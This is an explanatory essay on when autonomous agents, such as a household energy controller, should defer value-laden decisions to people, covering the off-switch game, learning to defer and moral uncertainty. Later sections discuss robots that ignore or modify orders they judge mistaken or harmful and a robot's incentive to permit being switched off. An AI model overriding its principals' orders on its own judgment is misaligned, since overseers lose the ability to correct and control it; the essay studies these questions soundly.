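# When autonomous agents should defer to humans on value-laden decisions, and how to combine human preferences

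## What is a value-laden decision, and what does deferring mean?

An autonomous agent is a program or machine that chooses its actions and carries them out without waiting for a person to approve each one. *Embedded Ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier) cites a definition of autonomy as the capacity to operate independently of a human operator while behaving in non-trivial ways in a complex and changing environment. Examples of such agents include software that runs a building's energy supply, a self-driving car and an assistant that handles office mail. Each will eventually face a value-laden decision, which the facts alone do not settle because the right answer depends on how much weight each of several competing values deserves. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) describes values as the factors, both individual and shared,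 that guide people's decisions. An agent defers to a person when it leaves a decision to them instead of acting on its own choice. Some papers call this "escalating".

Suppose an agent decides, hour by hour, how much energy a house consumes, stores, gives to the neighbours, buys and sells. The house has solar panels and a small battery, and it belongs to a neighbourhood grid with a limited power source of its own and a link to the national grid. The people who live there, the agent's users, installed it so that they would not have to think about any of this. *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin) simulates agents for buildings of this sort and gives them four values to respect: well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. Well-being means enough energy for the comfort of the people inside, and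 affordability means a bill within their budget. Equity means that the neighbours' homes should not go cold to keep this one warm. Environmental sustainability means trading as little as possible with the national grid.

On a sunny afternoon in May, the agent may well satisfy all four. At seven o'clock this evening, the battery is nearly empty, the neighbourhood source cannot supply everyone, and power from the national grid is expensive. The agent can keep the house warm and the bill low by taking a large share of the neighbourhood's supply, which leaves less for the neighbours. It can also buy from the national grid or turn the heating down, and no measurement would show which of the three options is correct.

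### Facts, wishes and disagreements

The agent may not know whether the sun will shine tomorrow. If it does, the panels can refill the battery, so the agent can safely use up the remaining charge tonight. This uncertainty is factual, and the agent can reduce it by getting a better forecast, adding a sensor, or waiting an hour. The user has no special authority on this question and probably knows less about it than a weather service.

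A perfect forecast would still leave open what this user wants: a warm living room, say, or a smaller bill. That question has an answer, but only the person can supply it. The agent can ask, or it can infer the answer from choices the person made earlier; both are forms of preference elicitation. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, work on the inference. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working back from someone's behaviour to the goals that would explain it.)

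The answer also changes with circumstances. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of Chaput's doctoral thesis, notes that people rank values differently from one another, and that the same person may rank them differently in summer and in winter, depending on resistance to cold, the cost of heating and the climate. Chaput and colleagues think that foreseeing every situation and writing down a preference for each would be daunting for users, and perhaps unfeasible. This is a reason to ask users when a conflict arises rather than when the system is installed.

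Now suppose that two people live in the house. Anna feels the cold and wants 21 degrees, while Ben pays the bill and wants 17. Both are sure what they want and have told the agent, so more questions will not settle the temperature unless one of them changes their mind. The agent needs either a procedure for turning two preferences into one decision, such as a vote, or an agreement that Anna and Ben reach between themselves.

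Nineteen degrees, the average of what Anna and Ben want, may be a fair compromise, in which case someone should choose compromise as the rule and be able to say why. Averaging the readings of two inaccurate thermometers can bring us closer to the true temperature, but Anna and Ben's preferences are not estimates of a correct answer. Asking only Ben, because the app happens to be on his phone, is also a rule, and a worse one. McKinlay and colleagues reviewed 172 papers on value alignment, the effort to make autonomous agents act in accordance with human values. Their definition of alignment covers this problem, since it includes balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups.

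In practice the kinds of uncertainty mix. The user and the agent often have different information, which *Thesis of Timon Deschamps* lists as one of the ways deploying an autonomous agent can go wrong. A user who replies "keep it warm" without knowing that the price has tripled since lunch has expressed a preference that depends on a false belief. An agent that asks about values should therefore include the relevant facts with the question.

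### What counts as deferring

Deferring means giving the decision to a person. The agent lists its options, the person picks one, and the agent carries it out even if its own calculation ranked another option higher.

An agent can ask a user a question without deferring. If it asks "Will anyone be home after nine?", it is getting a missing fact and still decides how to set the heating itself. It defers if it asks "The neighbours are short of power tonight. Shall I take a full share, buy at the high price or turn the heating down?", because the user then makes the decision.

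Refusing differs from deferring because it leaves the decision with nobody. If an office assistant declines to draft a letter, no letter is written. But a household agent's refusal can still affect other people. If it declines to set the heating, the heating stays where it was, and the house keeps drawing power from a supply that the neighbours also need. Deferring has the same problem when the user is asleep or out, because the agent needs a default until the user replies, and choosing that default is itself a value-laden decision.

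A person may also overrule the agent after it has acted. Suppose the agent buys power at seven, and Ben sees the cost at eight and forbids any more purchases. He had no say in the first purchase, and the money is gone. When an action is easy to reverse, this differs little from deferring. If an agent sets the thermostat to 18 and Anna can turn it up, she is chilly for only a few minutes. But overruling a car after it has swerved does very little good.

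Chaput and colleagues argue that humans should make some decisions because machines alone cannot settle certain conflicts between values, "at least not how humans would like them to be settled". A system could choose at random or minimise total harm, but they think either method is unlikely to meet people's expectations. Their design assumes this, and they run no experiment to test it. The argument is persuasive when the user's own comfort and money are at stake, but less so for equity, because the neighbours who stand to lose heat are not asked.

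### How a learning agent rates its options

The agents in this simulated neighbourhood learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical feedback. A *state* is the situation as the agent observes it. In the simulator that Chaput and colleagues used, it consists of eleven numbers, including the charge in the battery and the energy available in the neighbourhood. An *action* is what the agent does, here a set of six quantities of energy to consume, store, give, buy or sell. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the action was. The agent isn't told which action would have been best, so it has to find out by trying.

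A reward covers only the present step. Emptying the battery at six o'clock may earn a high reward and leave the house with no reserve at nine. The agent therefore keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state. This estimate is the *Q-value*, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, an earlier chapter of the same thesis, gives the standard rule by which the agent corrects the estimate after every step:

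Q(s, a) ← α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − α) Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is the highest Q-value of any action a′ in that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the old estimate. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the Q-value for emptying the battery is 2.0, the action earns a reward of 0.8, and the best Q-value afterwards, with no charge left, is 1.0. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.9 × 1.0) + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.97. The Q-value falls despite the decent reward because the action leads to a state with a low Q-value.

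When each action has a single number, the agent chooses the action with the highest one. To keep the values separate, designers replace the single reward with a list that has one component for each value. The Q-value also becomes a list, and the agent updates each entry separately. But it is then unclear which Q-value is "the highest". For example, (1, 0.5) is better than (0.8, 2) on the first value but worse on the second, and the numbers alone don't determine which is better overall.

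One kind of comparison survives. A list x *Pareto-dominates* a list y if x is at least as good on every value and strictly better on at least one:

x dominates y ⇔ xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i, and xⱼ > yⱼ for at least one j

The *Pareto front* is the set of actions that no other action dominates. The Q-values below for the January evening are invented for illustration, and 1 is the best attainable value.

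| Action | Well-being | Affordability | Equity | Environmental sustainability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a large share of the neighbourhood's supply | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Buy from the national grid | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Turn the heating down | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Buy from the national grid, then sell part back at a loss | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.475 |

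Compared with simply buying, buying and then selling part back does worse on well-being, affordability and environmental sustainability, and no better on equity, so the agent can discard it without consulting anyone. The remaining actions form the Pareto front, and choosing among them requires someone to say how much each value matters.

All of this assumes that the Q-values are roughly right. In an example from *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, an agent has tried one action many times and rates it (0.8, 0.7). It has tried another action once and rates it (1, 0.3). The two values appear to conflict, but if the single trial was lucky and the second action's true ratings are (0.75, 0.3), the first action is better on both values and there is no conflict. More practice would resolve this factual uncertainty, so asking the user at this point would waste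 their time. The design in that chapter therefore has the agent explore its actions before asking.

### What a single score loses

Many designs combine the rewards into one score, often an average, instead of keeping them in a list. The last column of the table shows this score. Every action on the Pareto front scores 0.6, so an agent that sees only that column has no basis for choosing between them. Its user would never learn that keeping the house warm that evening disadvantaged the neighbours. This can happen with as few as two values. An action that half-satisfies both, (0.5, 0.5), has the same average as one that satisfies the first completely and the second not at all, (1, 0).

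Changing the formula does not help much. If the score is the lowest entry, (0.2, 0.2) ties with (0.2, 0.8), so the agent ignores an improvement in the second entry that leaves the first unchanged. If the score is the product, (0.3, 0.3) ties with (0.1, 0.9). Unequal weights produce different ties. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, (0.5, 0.5) scores the same as (0.6, 0.1).

Averaging warmth and savings into a single score accurately represents what Anna wants if she would trade a little warmth for an equal amount of savings, whatever the temperature and the bill. A tie then means that she has no preference between the options. However, an engineer usually sets the weights. In a 2022 guide to reinforcement learning with several objectives, quoted in *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, Hayes and colleagues object that this is a semi-blind manual process that keeps the people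 who ought to decide from making an informed trade-off. They add that it makes decisions harder to explain, cannot express every kind of preference, and requires retraining or updating the agent when preferences change.

Users may struggle to set the weights themselves. According to the same chapter, a layperson would probably not know how changing the weights from 0.33 and 0.67 to 0.4 and 0.6 would affect the agent's behaviour. A more basic problem is that an agent can only defer to humans on a conflict it can detect, and a single score no longer shows that the values conflict.

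### When every option is unsatisfactory

*Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* starts from Vincent Bonnemains's definition of the hard cases in his 2019 doctoral thesis. He calls a situation a dilemma if at least two decisions are possible and each is unsatisfactory "either by nature or by the consequences".

That last phrase covers two ways of finding fault with a decision, which correspond to two families of moral theory. Under deontological theories, a decision can be wrong because of the act itself or its motives, so taking more than a fair share of a scarce supply may be wrong even if no neighbour notices the cold. Turning the heating down breaks no rule, but it may be wrong under consequentialist theories, which are based on results, if it leaves a frail user shivering. Bonnemains had already worked with both families in *Embedded Ethics*, whose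 formal approach computes whether a decision is acceptable under several ethical frameworks, including utilitarian and deontological ethics.

His model is symbolic, whereas a learning agent has Q-values, which vary by degree. The thesis chapter connects the two through regret. If the only actions score (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) on two values, whichever action the agent takes, the other would have done better on one of them.

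Chaput and colleagues let each user determine when a decision is unsatisfactory by setting a minimum level for each value. The January evening can therefore be a dilemma for one household but not for another. If any regret made a decision unsatisfactory, that evening would be a dilemma for every household, as would any other evening with more than one action on the Pareto front and no exact ties. The agent would then be asking questions constantly.

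## When does asking a person give a better outcome than acting?

Every question takes some of the user's time and attention, so asking makes sense only if the answer is likely to improve what the agent does. The usual model of this trade-off comes from work on a different problem, whether a machine would let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot that is considering an action, such as buying power from the national grid. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

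*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) emphasises that the game models any situation in which an agent can defer a decision to a human. For a household agent, "off" can mean dropping a proposal to change the heating.

### The off-switch game

The action has a *utility* U for the person, a number that measures how good or bad the outcome would be for her. Switching off has a utility of 0. The robot aims to maximize her utility, but it does not know U and has only a probability for each value U might take. The person knows U but cannot write down all the preferences behind it for the robot in advance.

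Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets an action of utility U go ahead. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is then

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's probabilities. The first term is the expected utility of waiting. The second is the expected utility of acting or of switching off, whichever is higher.

Theorem 1 of the paper assumes a rational person, who allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Δ is then never negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, Δ is positive and waiting is better than every alternative.

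In the proof, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Waiting therefore has the same result as acting at once when the action is good and the same result as switching off when it is bad, which is the better result in each case. A robot that does not wait has to choose between acting and switching off without knowing whether the action is good, so it does worse whenever it chooses wrongly.

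Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to a standard theorem of decision theory, under which free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Someone who receives a free weather forecast can ignore it, and gains if it changes their plans for the better. In the game, the person's answer is useful only because it depends on U, and so gives information about whether U is positive or negative. If the switch tripped at random, waiting would sometimes lead to acting and sometimes to switching off, which on average is no better than always choosing the better of the two.

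The argument holds even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, although the expected gain may then be small. A completely certain robot learns nothing from the answer, so asking a rational person doesn't help, and asking someone who sometimes errs makes the expected outcome worse.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The table shows the average result of each choice.

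| Choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a person who never errs | +10 | 0 | 7 |
| Ask a person who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 7 − 13e |

Asking an error-free person yields an average outcome of 7, because the agent keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. In the last row, the person errs with probability e whether the action is good or bad. Blocking good actions lowers the average outcome by 0.7 × 10 × e = 7e, and allowing bad ones lowers it by 0.3 × 20 × e = 6e. Deferring therefore yields 7 − 13e on average, which is better than the 1 from acting when e is below 6/13, or about 46%.

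In this example, a person who is only slightly better than a coin toss is worth asking because the agent's own best guess is poor. If the action were good with probability 0.9, acting would yield 7 and deferring would yield 9 − 11e, so asking would be better only if the person's error rate e were below 2/11, or about 18%.

People may block good actions and allow bad ones at different rates. Wängberg and colleagues show that, for any beliefs the agent has and any pattern of human error, the agent's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average utility if it is good and if it is bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. In the example, if the person blocks good actions with probability b and allows bad ones with probability d, deferring yields 7(1 − b) − 6d. A user who taps "yes" on every request has b = 0 and d = 1, so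 deferring yields 1, the same as acting without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more specific pattern, in which people err less often when more is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how erratic the person is. As β approaches 0, she becomes rational, and as it grows, her choice approaches a coin toss. With β = 10, the person in the example blocks the good action 27% of the time and allows the bad one 12% of the time, and deferring yields about 4.4.

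If the robot's beliefs about U also follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how fast the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its utility, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person responds to how good the action is. The second term is the expected loss if the person overruled the robot for reasons unrelated to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because its uncertainty about what to do is low and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it.

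In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but making agents so uncertain that they always prefer to ask would make them ineffective.

### How much can a question cost?

If we also count the utility k that the user loses by being asked, deferring in the example yields 7 − 13e − k. Asking an error-free person is then worthwhile if k is below 6. This limit falls to 4.7 at an error rate of 10% and to 2.1 at 30%.

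DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule for agents that run on language models. The agent predicts which of two options the person would prefer, and estimates the probability p that this prediction is right. Asking costs the person some time and effort. Acting on a wrong prediction costs more, and acting on a right one costs nothing. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − p) × cost of an error, and the agent should ask if this is more than the cost of asking:

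(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of asking

p < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. The threshold is 50% if an error is only twice as bad, and 95% if it is twenty times as bad. The rule agrees with the off-switch example, where p is 0.7 and wrongly acting loses 20. The agent should ask an error-free person if 0.7 < 1 − k/20, which again means k < 6.

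The comparison between asking and guessing wrong should include everything that the answer affects. If one answer would settle the same choice on ten similar evenings, a wrong guess repeated each time is forty times as bad as asking, instead of four, and the threshold rises from 75% to 97.5%. An agent that can reuse answers should therefore be more willing to ask than one that must ask every time.

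The rule works only if the agent estimates p, its chance of being right, accurately. Suppose a question carries a loss of 1 and an error a loss of 4, so the threshold is 75%. An agent that overestimates p by 15 percentage points stops asking when p is only 60%. If p is 65%, acting has an expected loss of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, which is 0.4 more than asking. An agent that underestimates p by 15 points keeps asking until p reaches 90%. If p is 85%, it takes a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.6. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a larger constant bias, in either direction, means a higher expected loss. They also found that language models differ widely in the thresholds they apply.

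A threshold on p is crude when the agent has many possible actions and questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes how an agent can instead estimate the value of each question directly. The agent samples something the user might want from its current probabilities, simulates how a user who wanted that would answer, updates its probabilities on that answer, and works out how well it could then act. It averages over many samples to get the value of the question, then subtracts a penalty for asking. The method also accounts for the user's chance to correct an action afterwards, so asking in advance is worth less when mistakes are easy to undo.

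In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds, and its largest advantage, 1.36 points of utility, came when questions carried a high penalty. This is good evidence that agents can weigh the drawbacks of asking a question when the task has a clear goal. It is weaker evidence about value conflicts, since whether a diagnosis is right doesn't depend on what the patient thinks of it.

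### Comparing the agent with the person

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule treats the human's preference as the correct answer, so the person is never wrong. Older work on deferring to experts does not assume this. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, study a system in which a model either makes a prediction or passes the case to a human decision-maker. In rejection learning, the established approach, the model incurs a fixed penalty for each case it passes on, however well the human handles it. In *learning to defer*, the penalty is the loss from the human's decision. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches can be made equivalent if the human's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who is always right.

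Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. A model trained by rejection learning would pass those cases to a doctor because it is uncertain about them. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain prediction. Likewise, if the doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases. In tests with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, Madras and colleagues found that learning to defer improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system.

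Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the optimal rule for the case where every mistake costs the same. The model should defer if the expert's chance of being right about this case is at least as high as its own. If asking also has a cost, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, the agent subtracts it from the expert's chance:

defer if p ≤ (the person's chance of being right) − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

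DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive this threshold for a person who is always right. If an error is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask that person when it is less than 75% sure. For a person who is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 65%, so an agent that is 70% sure should ask only the person who is always right.

To learn the rule, the model needs past cases that record both the expert's decision and the correct answer. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible output. Training always pushes the model towards the correct answer, and also towards deferring in cases where the expert was right. This lets the model specialise. In one of their illustrations, the data contain two groups of cases, and the expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained on all the cases would fit neither group well, but one that leaves the larger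 group to the expert can concentrate on the smaller one. Later research on the method covers choosing among several experts (*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, 2026) and experts who vary (*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, 2026).

### Should the agent always obey?

An agent that defers carries out the person's choice. If people make mistakes, it could instead treat their choice as evidence of what they want and do what seems best. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent gives up by obeying. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot decides whether to comply. The robot aims to serve the person's preferences, which it can learn only from the orders.

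Anna has set the heating to 21 degrees on every cold evening this winter, but tonight she enters 12, perhaps because she swapped the digits. A robot that always obeys will let the house get cold, while one that also considers her earlier orders may keep it at 21. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of all the orders so far never does worse, on average, than one that simply obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never makes mistakes. In simulations, a robot that used a simpler method of estimating preferences also eventually outperformed one that always obeyed. As it learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. When the person was more erratic, the robot took longer to learn but eventually gained more.

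These results hold only if the robot has the right model of what people care about. Suppose that Anna tells the agent to take less of the neighbourhood's supply because the family next door has a new baby. If the agent's model includes only warmth and cost, it may treat her order as a mistake and ignore it, because the order gives her a colder house or a higher bill. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with such gaps in their models obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models contained irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

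Milli and colleagues suggest a check for this problem. The robot obeys its first orders, ten in their simulation, and tests whether each one would be the best action under some set of preferences that its model can represent. If too many fail, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This advice matters especially for value-laden decisions, because an order that reflects a value the designer forgot can look like an error.

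### Options that the person cannot rank

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines the off-switch game with learning from the person's past choices. The person first sends the robot a list of comparisons, for example that she prefers one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The robot uses them to estimate each option's utility and how uncertain that estimate is. It then decides whether to implement a new option, keep the existing one or defer to her. The person may pick the wrong option when she compares two whose utilities are close.

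They object that Wängberg and colleagues represent an irrational person as someone who tries to minimise their own utility, which is an odd description of human error. The objection does not affect the arithmetic above, because with only two options, any mistake means picking the worse one. Benavoli and colleagues' model gives similar results. If the person makes no mistakes and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always optimal. If she does make mistakes, deferring can be optimal only if the robot is uncertain, and then it depends on how large the uncertainty and the error are. If communication also reduces utility, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a person who is always right.

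They also simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot received 30 error-prone comparisons and estimated the utilities by one of four methods. The robot never deferred when it used the method that kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network might. With the other three methods, which tracked uncertainty, it did defer, and its decisions were similar across all three. The people were simulated too, so the results show what the mathematics implies for each estimation method, not how useful real people's answers would be.

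Benavoli and colleagues then consider a person who cannot rank two options. In one version, the options' utilities are too close for her to tell apart, and she accepts both. The model values the result of asking her at the utility of either option, minus a small penalty for imprecision. If the robot already knows the utilities, it should not ask her here.

In another version, the person has several competing utilities, which fits the household agent's four values. One option is then clearly better than another only if it Pareto-dominates the other. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the robot is uncertain and the person is rational, no alternative dominates deferring. This is much weaker than proving that deferring is best. On the January evening, three options were undominated, so dominance did not settle the choice between them. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would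 be undecided in such cases. They expect it to defer more often, since several utilities are harder to estimate than one, but they do not prove this.

### Does the person know which outcome is better?

All these models assume that one outcome is better than another and that the person can to some extent tell which. These assumptions are easiest to defend when the question is about facts. Ask2Decide, the test in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), gives an agent a planning problem with some facts missing and lets it question someone who has them. A program that solves the full problem can compute how much worse the plan would be without each fact, and so whether a question was worth asking. No such program can settle a question of values, such as whether Anna should prefer a warm room to a fair share for the neighbours.

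DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge in an appendix that their dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save have no objectively correct answer. They can still compare a model's predictions with people's choices, but this measures how well the model predicts people, not whether those people chose well.

A designer could accept this and define the right decision as whatever the user would choose. Then p is the probability that the agent predicts that choice correctly, and the cost rule still applies. This works well when Anna is home alone and deciding how warm she wants to be. She may press the wrong button, but she judges her own comfort better than the agent does.

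Asking a person works less well when they lack information. In their off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person knows the action's utility, but a user who hasn't seen the current price of electricity may misjudge that utility. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to cases where the person and the assistant observe different things.

More information may not help if she has no settled view of how much warmth to give up for the neighbours. Her answer could depend on her mood or on how the agent words the question, and people's moral judgements sometimes change when researchers ask them again. In the models above, an answer that varies for no good reason has little value as information, even if she gives it confidently.

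The cost rule has a further problem, because how bad an error is depends on the user's values. Suppose the agent is 80% sure Anna would take the large share of the neighbourhood's supply. If she cares little about equity, a wrong guess might be twice as bad for her as being asked, and the agent should act. If she cares a lot, it might be twenty times as bad, and the agent should ask. So the agent needs some idea of how she weighs equity before it can decide whether to ask her about it. It could use an average. If it considers both possibilities equally likely, and is equally likely to be right in either case, a wrong guess is on average eleven times as bad as asking. The agent should then act only if it is at least about 91% sure, so at 80% it should ask.

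Finally, Theorem 1 concerns the utility of the person who answers. Suppose that taking the large share is worth +10 to Anna's household and −15 to the neighbours. If she considers only her own household, she will always approve it, and she will be right by her own utility. If the agent should also count the neighbours, the total is −5, so her approval is a mistake every time. Asking her would then be no better than acting without asking. For the theorem to cover the neighbours' interests, the agent would have to ask someone whose answer takes their losses into account.

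## Should the agent ever settle a value conflict by itself?

The expected-value case for deferring weakens as the agent gets better at predicting what its user would choose. If a wrong guess is twenty times as bad as asking a question, an agent that is right 99% of the time should stop asking. But some reasons for leaving the decision to a person apply no matter how well the agent would choose. Other reasons favor acting alone even when the agent might choose badly.

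### Why defer if the agent would choose well?

Anna may want to decide for herself how to trade warmth against money, even if the agent could predict her choice. Most people would object to a friend who always ordered for them in restaurants, even if the friend guessed accurately. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites a similar principle for clinicians, the World Health Organization's principle of human autonomy, under which they must remain able to exercise independent judgement and "the final decision should remain with humans".

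Acting on a correct prediction can also deprive the user of a chance to change her mind. Chaput and colleagues expect people to learn from the dilemmas an agent shows them, because they may discover a conflict they had overlooked and reconsider their preferences. If the agent correctly predicts that Anna would take the large share of the neighbourhood's supply, and takes it without asking her, she may never notice that the neighbours went short. McKinlay and colleagues point out that autonomous agents' actions may shape human values as well as carry them out.

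Responsibility is a separate argument. If the family next door spends a night without heating, they will want someone to answer for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for this. *Tracking* means the system's behaviour responds to a human's reasons. *Tracing* means the behaviour leads back to a human who understood it and could influence it. Both conditions hold if Anna chose the large share knowing what it would do to the neighbours. Perhaps neither holds if the agent chose it using weights an engineer set two years earlier. But Anna could also be responsible without answering a question every evening, if she knowingly set a rule and let the agent follow it.

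The argument from legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide. The neighbours can object to Anna about her choice, but they cannot easily contest the weights an engineer sets. Still, nobody gave Anna the right to decide how much heat the neighbours get, so the agent should perhaps defer to the whole neighbourhood on that question.

Chaput and colleagues claim more generally that humans are the "source of truth" for ethics. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* presents a similar claim, "ethics comes from humans", as a design assumption. The claim could mean only that a system contains no values except those people put into it. That is true of their system, but a designer could accept it and still write a rule that settles every conflict without asking. The claim could also mean that whatever the user judges acceptable is acceptable, in which case the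 agent could never know better than its user. But a user who sets her minimum for equity to zero does not make it acceptable to leave the neighbours in the cold.

In this design, users set the minimum levels, and the agent acts alone whenever some action meets all of them. Chaput and colleagues also give a practical reason to involve people. A value such as human dignity may be impossible to specify formally, so designers reward or punish a few aspects they can identify, and a user may notice one the designers missed.

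### When should the agent act alone?

A car that has one second to avoid a collision cannot consult its passenger. A household agent usually has longer, but the user may be asleep, delirious with fever, or six years old. Asking someone who does not understand the question does not give them more autonomy, and holding them responsible for the result would be unfair.

The user may also be competent and available but indifferent to someone else's safety. Suppose Ben orders the agent to turn off the heating in his elderly lodger's room during a hard frost. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) draw on research into "intelligent disobedience", which holds that an agent should sometimes refuse or modify an order that would cause harm, while still trying to achieve what the person wanted. Here the agent might keep the lodger's room heated and lower Ben's bill by turning down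 the heating in empty rooms. But an agent with a poor model of people's values may also disobey good orders. Allowing it to disobey only to prevent serious harms that almost everyone recognises would reduce this risk.

Constant questions also burden the user. According to the thesis chapter, a system that asks for the right decision at every step cancels the benefit of automation. An agent that decides hourly makes 8,760 decisions a year, and if one in ten involves a conflict, the user faces 876 questions, or more than two a day. The problem is worse with agents that carry out long tasks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, their design makes it impossible for a person to approve each action.

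### Choosing under moral uncertainty

An agent that has to act alone still needs a way to choose. It could follow one moral theory, but philosophers disagree about which theory is correct. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adapt a philosophical proposal for acting without resolving that disagreement. The agent has a *credence* in each theory, which is its degree of belief that the theory is right, and the credences add up to 1. Each theory gives every action a score, its *choiceworthiness*. The simplest method is to choose the action with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*:

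E(a) = Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ(a)

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ(a) is the score that theory gives to action a.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested their methods on small grid-world variants of the trolley problem. In one variant, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards two other people, or push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley but harms him. The utilitarian score counts everyone who is harmed. The deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes, and treats pushing someone as worse than diverting the trolley. With five people in the group, the scores are as follows.

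| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Expected choiceworthiness, credence 0.5 in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

When the agent has equal credence in both theories, it diverts the trolley, which is neither theory's first choice but is acceptable to both. If its credence in utilitarianism falls to 0.1, it does nothing.

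Multiplying the utilitarian scores by 100, as if the designer had chosen a smaller unit of harm, doesn't change how the theory ranks the actions. But the agent now pushes the man, even with a credence in utilitarianism of only 0.1. The expected scores are −13.6 for pushing, −20.9 for diverting and −50 for doing nothing. Expected choiceworthiness therefore requires a common scale for the theories, and there is no obvious way to decide how much utilitarian harm equals one broken rule. Ecoffet and Lehman think the theories may be fundamentally incomparable.

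Another proposal is that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, whatever the scale of its scores. One way to do this is *Nash voting*, in which the designer trains a separate subagent for each theory and gives each the same budget of votes. At every step, the subagents vote for or against each action, the program weights the votes by credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Voting uses up the budget, so a subagent that uses all of it now has no influence later.

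In the trolley test, Nash voting essentially never chose to divert the trolley. Each subagent put all its votes on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence won, however small its lead. In a simpler variant with only one choice, the result also didn't depend on how many people were in danger. It did when the agent faced two such choices in a row, because the subagents then had a reason to save votes for a more serious case.

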